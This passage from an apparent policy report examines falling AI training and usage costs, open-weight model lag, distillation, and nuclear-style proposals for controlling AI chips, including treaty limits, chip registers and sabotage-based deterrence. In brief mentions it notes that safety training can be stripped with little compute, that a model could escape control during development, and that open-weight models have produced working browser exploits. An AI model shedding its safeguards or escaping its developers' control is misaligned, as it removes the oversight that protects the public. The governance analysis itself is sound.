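The compute requirement falls a hundredfold, to 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. The cost falls a hundredfold sooner, in 3.1 years at the slower rate and 2.1 at the faster one. A training run that needs 43,000 H100s for three months today would need about 530 after four years at the slower rate, and 33 at the faster one.

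A legal threshold fixed in FLOP would miss more models with a given capability every year. Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute have a dangerous capability. Within a year, a developer could produce the same capability with a third of the compute and stay outside the law. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they don't know whether to divide it by three or by six, and they would have to inspect many more developers. A fixed threshold would still cover the newest and largest models as long as the largest training runs kept growing.

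Past training costs have fallen at roughly these rates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images in the ImageNet dataset with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model, which outscored the original GPT-4 on many tests, at $5.6 million in late 2024. The two figures imply a fall of about fivefold a year, but DeepSeek's covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it.

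### The price of using a model

Most people use models that someone else trained, so what they pay depends on the cost of running a model. Researchers can measure how this cost changes by choosing a test score and tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches it.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given test score fell, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, and bases its estimates on the models that offered the best value when they appeared. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On a software engineering test the estimate was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and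 had a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen.

Epoch AI found much faster falls in the price per token. The price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on one of six tests fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score, with a median of 50-fold. For example, matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. That was an easy target, since GPT-4 scored only 33% on questions where guessing gets 25%. The difference between the estimates compounds, so after three years a 5-fold annual fall makes a capability 125 times cheaper, while a 50-fold fall makes it 125,000 times cheaper.

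Part of the disagreement comes from reasoning models, which generate many more tokens per answer. Epoch AI left them out, while Gundlach and colleagues included them and counted every token. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that Epoch AI's data include an unusually rapid early period, but this explanation is doubtful because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024, by a median of 200-fold a year. Some of Epoch AI's trends use only four data points, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had nearly ten times as many models per test. The lower estimates from Gundlach and colleagues probably better reflect what a user pays for a finished piece of work.

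Prices can also fall because companies accept smaller profits. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that the cost of a given score fell 3.2-fold a year on the science questions and 3.3-fold on mathematics, close to the lower estimate for training. However, this result depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score did not clearly fall after the same adjustment.

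Genewein and colleagues use a cautious estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a project that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They imagine that almost anyone could then afford projects such as generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts or translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language. They add that useful work may later require larger models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

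Demand could also slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That capacity is growing faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Meanwhile, the cost of using the best available model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year on the tests Gundlach and colleagues studied. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold. On the science questions, about half of the progress coincided with higher spending.

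### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can take back published weights, so the lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long anyone can withhold a capability. The table shows how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights stay secret. The cyber estimates for 2025 and mid-2026 come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The others are Epoch AI's estimates, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

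| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Checking furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The estimates of general capability use the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not the four in the title. The mismatch may arise because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big release, an open-weight model can be many points behind the best closed model, even if it would have matched the best one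 available a few months earlier. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so the gap between open-weight models and the best existing models, released or not, is probably larger.

AISI's mid-2026 estimate is a range because the lag depended on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do against well-protected companies.

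CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to Opus 4.6's but well below those of the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability so far, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's October estimate covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, but uses different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

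GLM-5.3 can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Open-weight models are also cheap for what they can do. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, the older closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28.

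Many of these models still need a server, but in August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models for particular tests. The lag may also have grown in the more than a year since that estimate, because frontier models now depend more on long reasoning, which a single card can do only slowly.

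### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers send a strong model many questions, collect its answers and sometimes its reasoning, discard the wrong answers, and train a weaker model to reproduce the rest. This takes much less trial and error than reinforcement learning, in which a model may need hundreds of attempts to find one correct solution to a hard problem.

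In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had used its own models to produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in four days. But the starting model was already strong, and its original training had taken thousands of times as much compute.

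Some AI companies accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the rival models.

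Distillation cannot fully explain why followers stay so close. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well but improved little on tasks that those answers didn't cover. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The company has been developing this line of models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

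Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because it takes so little compute. Companies that sell access to a model can hide its reasoning, limit the number of questions per account and ban suspicious users. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but any useful answer a company sells could also be used to train another model.

### Why the leaders may stay ahead

Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

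performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ gives the number of operations that money buys, and fₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips raise fₕ and better algorithms raise fₐ. Each level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it, which is called the access effect. Every budget, including the largest, also buys better performance than before, which is called the performance effect.

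Suppose a new capability would cost $2 billion to train today, and training costs fall 4.5-fold a year. A company that spends $500 million on a training run can reach the capability after 11 months. A company that spends $5 million needs four years, and an enthusiast with $50,000 needs seven. When the $5 million company gets there, the $500 million company can train a model with 100 times as much effective compute, or about 3,900 times as much if it has raised its spending 2.5-fold each year.

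The measured gap between closed and open-weight models is much smaller than that. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.2-fold difference in effective compute. The developers of the best open-weight models are therefore unlike the smaller company in the example. They may spend heavily, use distillation, or have unusually good methods, or their models may do better on tests than in everyday work.

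The first system to have a new general capability will usually still need great resources, though specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 are an exception. The most capable model at any time is likely to come from a developer who combines good algorithms with the most compute. Later developers can match that model with fewer resources because they know the goal is achievable and often roughly how to reach it, as the Soviet Union did when it built its first bomb. They may also be able to distil the first system.

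Being first gives the leaders time to prepare for wider access. AISI considers the lag in cyber capability a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good open-weight models. Four to seven months is enough to repair many faults in software that updates automatically, but probably not in old hospital or factory equipment. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have the advantage in some fields even when defenders have better AI. For example, defenders with an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker model.

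The leaders' advantage also depends on AI performance not having a low ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves performance on this task. When performance reaches a ceiling, the access effect continues while the performance effect stops, and the followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that early leaders may still keep customers who find it inconvenient to switch. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot.

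### The comparison with cryptography

Strong encryption spread in much the same way. For decades, governments could largely control it because it required specialised machines or expensive mainframes. Researchers at MIT made RSA public in 1977, a few years after British intelligence had secretly discovered the same method. At first few people could use it, because personal computers were too slow. By 1991 they were fast enough for Phil Zimmermann to release PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption. It soon spread abroad, despite American export controls.

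Those controls relied on a fixed number, as a FLOP threshold would. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In January 1997, a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of about 250 computers. Breaking a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Businesses needed stronger encryption to sell things online, and the US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

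Like cryptography, AI is expensive to develop and easy to copy, has many commercial uses, and runs on hardware that keeps getting cheaper. But encryption mainly protects people, so its spread did less harm than many officials had feared. AI can help attackers as much as defenders, so the spread of a dangerous AI capability could do much more harm.

Encryption also has a low ceiling. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, so making the key longer adds almost no protection against such an attack. An ordinary phone can therefore encrypt a message about as securely as a government can. Old AI capabilities may spread just as widely, but a phone running last year's model won't match a data centre running this year's unless AI reaches a ceiling too.

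## Proposals to control AI chips as fissile material is controlled

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so most nuclear-style proposals target the training stage, when the developer still needs thousands of chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members accept inspections in exchange for peaceful use of the technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues copy nuclear export controls and add deterrence in which governments threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Baker studied how nuclear inspectors check what countries declare, and whether the same methods would work for AI chips.

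All of these proposals face problems that barely affect nuclear inspectors. Ordinary businesses use AI chips, buyers already own millions of them, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, and the weights of many good models are already public.

### A limit on training

Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe that superintelligence built with methods like today's could cause human extinction. They want to halt its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead their proposed treaty and form its first Executive Council. Both countries would have a veto over the treaty's technical body, because the drafters think the treaty has to reflect how much power the two have over AI. Bernard Baruch, by contrast, had wanted punishments for nuclear violations that no great power could veto.

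The table shows the limits on training. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s would need, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' maximum speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
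| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

Anyone who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

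These limits are far below the amount of compute developers already use. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will get more capability from each FLOP. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

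The treaty does little about released weights. Governments can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded, so the treaty limits only further training. But some important changes to a model take very little compute. The distillation run described earlier used less than a tenth of the amount that would require approval, and removing a model's safety training can take even less.

### Finding and counting the chips

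To enforce the limits, the treaty would require owners to keep any connected group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in a declared facility. Few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find all such groups and submit a register of each chip's location and type, with serial numbers where available. They would then update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice, and even broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

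Large data centres could remain where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. They could still keep 16 H100s at home, enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model.

Chips that companies have already sold are the hardest to control. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation could perform the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. The search would therefore depend on sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers as well as satellites. A government that wanted to cheat could deliberately do a poor search of its own territory.

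Once a register of chips exists, checking it is easier. In the method Baker describes, inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site holds 10,000 chips or a million. Sampling can't reveal chips that nobody declared.

Baker suggests monitoring chip factories to catch undeclared chips. Instruments on chipmaking machines would count what they produce, and monitors at the exits would look for hidden shipments. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at each other's missile factories, where teams of 30 monitors lived nearby and could X-ray large objects on their way out. The method suits the chip industry because few factories make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would go further and stop production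 at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, so their proposal is more modest. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there.

Chips could also help show where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a distant computer within one millisecond must be within 150 km of it. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive early. Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could add this feature to existing chips through a software update, and could make chips shut down if they crossed a forbidden border. Scher and colleagues reply that the owner of a hidden chip could refuse the update. The feature would therefore work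 best on new chips that need regular permission to keep running.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Because AI has so many civilian uses, inspectors also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. Nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment and detect tiny particles of uranium on a cloth wiped over a surface. Baker finds no equivalent for AI, and nuclear treaties offer no experience of checking software.

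Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors and cameras watch the site, instruments measure its power use and network traffic, and officials rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running it does, so a data centre limited to slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

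Companies and armies would worry about exposing their secrets. Baker points out that nuclear powers solved a similar problem under New START, where inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. For AI, he suggests building a tamper-proof record of activity into each chip, which could show, without revealing the data, that its owner had followed the rules. This technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version secure against governments, and they know of little progress since that estimate appeared in 2024.

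They also warn that checking compliance would become much harder if existing models could do AI research, because inspectors would have to monitor what people asked those models to do as well as whether anyone was training new ones. In August 2025 the drafters did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. If that figure is even roughly right, a treaty that mainly controls training is already less adequate than it was in August 2025.

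### Restricting research

Limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP would not hold back AI capability for long if algorithms kept improving. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of that size would match the effective compute used for Grok 4 after 5.7 years. With sixfold annual growth, this would take 3.5 years, and if the treaty slowed growth to 1.3-fold a year, it would take almost 24 years. Most of the treaty's long-term effect therefore depends on its restrictions on research, which are its most controversial part.

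Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread over many unmonitored sites. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, and no one could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as finding drugs, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science but see no alternative, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

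To verify the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument weakens as AI systems do more of the research.

The nuclear model here is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Nuclear secrecy also began when governments employed most of the experts, whereas AI knowledge is already spread across companies and universities in many countries, much as cryptography was when export controls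 failed to contain it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. Their own plan relies on governments having a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

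Governments would start with spying. They could then secretly corrupt a rival's training run or make its chips fail more often, and if that didn't work, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations. Missile strikes would be a last resort and, according to the paper, probably unnecessary. The paper also says a country would be unlikely to protect its chips by putting them deep underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

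MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to strike first, based on what its spies think a training run might produce. This is closer to Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme after it was bombed. An AI project may also recover faster than a reactor, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one if they still have enough chips.

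Civilian use makes mistakes more likely, because the same data centre may both train a dangerous model and answer questions for millions of customers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree in advance on what would justify an attack, to build large data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules. Inspections would make MAIM more stable, but MAIM would then depend on much of the cooperation that a treaty requires.

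Falling compute needs would gradually make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. Sabotage also can't remove weights that people have already downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any system as capable as an expert virologist. They don't propose securing weights against the strongest intelligence agencies, because they think the necessary security would drive away foreign researchers and slow down the country that adopted it.

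### How long inspection systems take to build

Nuclear inspections became strict gradually. According to Baker, the IAEA's first system covered only research reactors because governments would not accept more. Over the 1960s it grew to cover all of a country's declared facilities. The Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared facilities, dates from 1997, forty years after the agency's founding.

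Agreements between the superpowers followed the same pattern. The first limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. On-site inspections came in 1987 for intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 for long-range ones. By comparison, Scher and colleagues would give governments four months to find and register every large group of AI chips. They also offer a slower version that begins with exchanging information, but they warn that more chips will spread in the meantime.

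Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI if engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if governments set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can easily extend. The IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but wider powers needed approval from each country's legislature and took years longer. To avoid such delays, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days.

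He estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, which is small beside the hundreds of billions that companies spend on AI. But he made this rough calculation in 2023, when there were far fewer AI chips, and it leaves out the cost of adding verification features to the chips.

The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem than the cost. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty. Baker still judges American monitoring adequate, because five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. But at a threefold improvement each year, five years of algorithmic progress would let a hidden project do 243 times as much with the same chips.

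### The record of American export controls

The largest real test of chip controls began in October 2022, when the United States started requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

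In October 2023 the government closed this gap by setting limits mainly on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's processing power but faster memory. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them, so the new rule restricted the training of frontier models more than their use.

Policy has since changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. The Trump administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25%.

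Nvidia has permission to sell chips in China but has not gained dependable business there, partly because Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying American chips. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data centres in China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

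Smugglers have supplied some of the chips that Chinese buyers couldn't get legally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them relabelled with the name of a fake company. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling is more than 50 times that.

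The controls' effect on Chinese AI is hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls mattered. But they have not given American companies a long lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

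Better enforcement alone might not extend that lead much. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing capacity, algorithmic progress of threefold a year would make up for losing all of them in less than five months. American companies would also benefit from better algorithms, so China would still be further behind in relative terms, and it would have fewer chips for running models. This record supports using export controls to slow a rival, but it falls far short of the accounting that a ban on large training runs would need.

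### Where governments stand

As of late 2026, no government has adopted anything close to the draft treaty. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). These talks resemble the first stage of Scher and colleagues' slower plan, but they don't limit training or let either country inspect the other's chips.

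On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which include Nvidia and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor chosen by the company is a much weaker check than an inspector from a rival country, who has a strong reason to look for cheating.

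Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect that to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger, just as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme changed governments' views on inspections.

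### Rules for the uses of AI

The AI Frontiers commentary and other critiques of the nuclear model propose regulating AI mainly through the sectors that use it, with shared technical standards. For example, a medical regulator would test software that diagnoses patients, and an aviation regulator would test software that flies aircraft. These regulators already know their fields and can act without first settling whether superintelligence is near. Countries whose governments don't trust each other enough to allow inspections could also adopt the same standards for testing models and reporting accidents.

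This approach suits most present uses of AI, and it avoids many of the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues admit their treaty would have. These include lost benefits from better AI, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and surveillance powers that a government could abuse. But sector rules can be slow. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

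The main objection is that a rule about how hospitals or airlines use AI doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model. If the harm comes from a model that escapes control during development, or from a criminal who ignores the rules, a sector regulator can't prevent it. Scher and colleagues add that technical standards can't require developers to make superintelligence safe while nobody knows how. They also doubt that society can always adapt in time, since an attacker may need only one new pathogen while defenders have to protect everyone.

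Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measures that apply after a model is trained but before it is used in a particular sector. Developers would check the identity of customers who wanted help with dangerous biology, as DNA synthesis companies screen theirs. Governments would test whether a model's safeguards worked, and the law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their model to build a weapon of mass destruction. These rules could reduce misuse of models that companies keep on their own servers, but they lose most of their effect once a model's weights are public.
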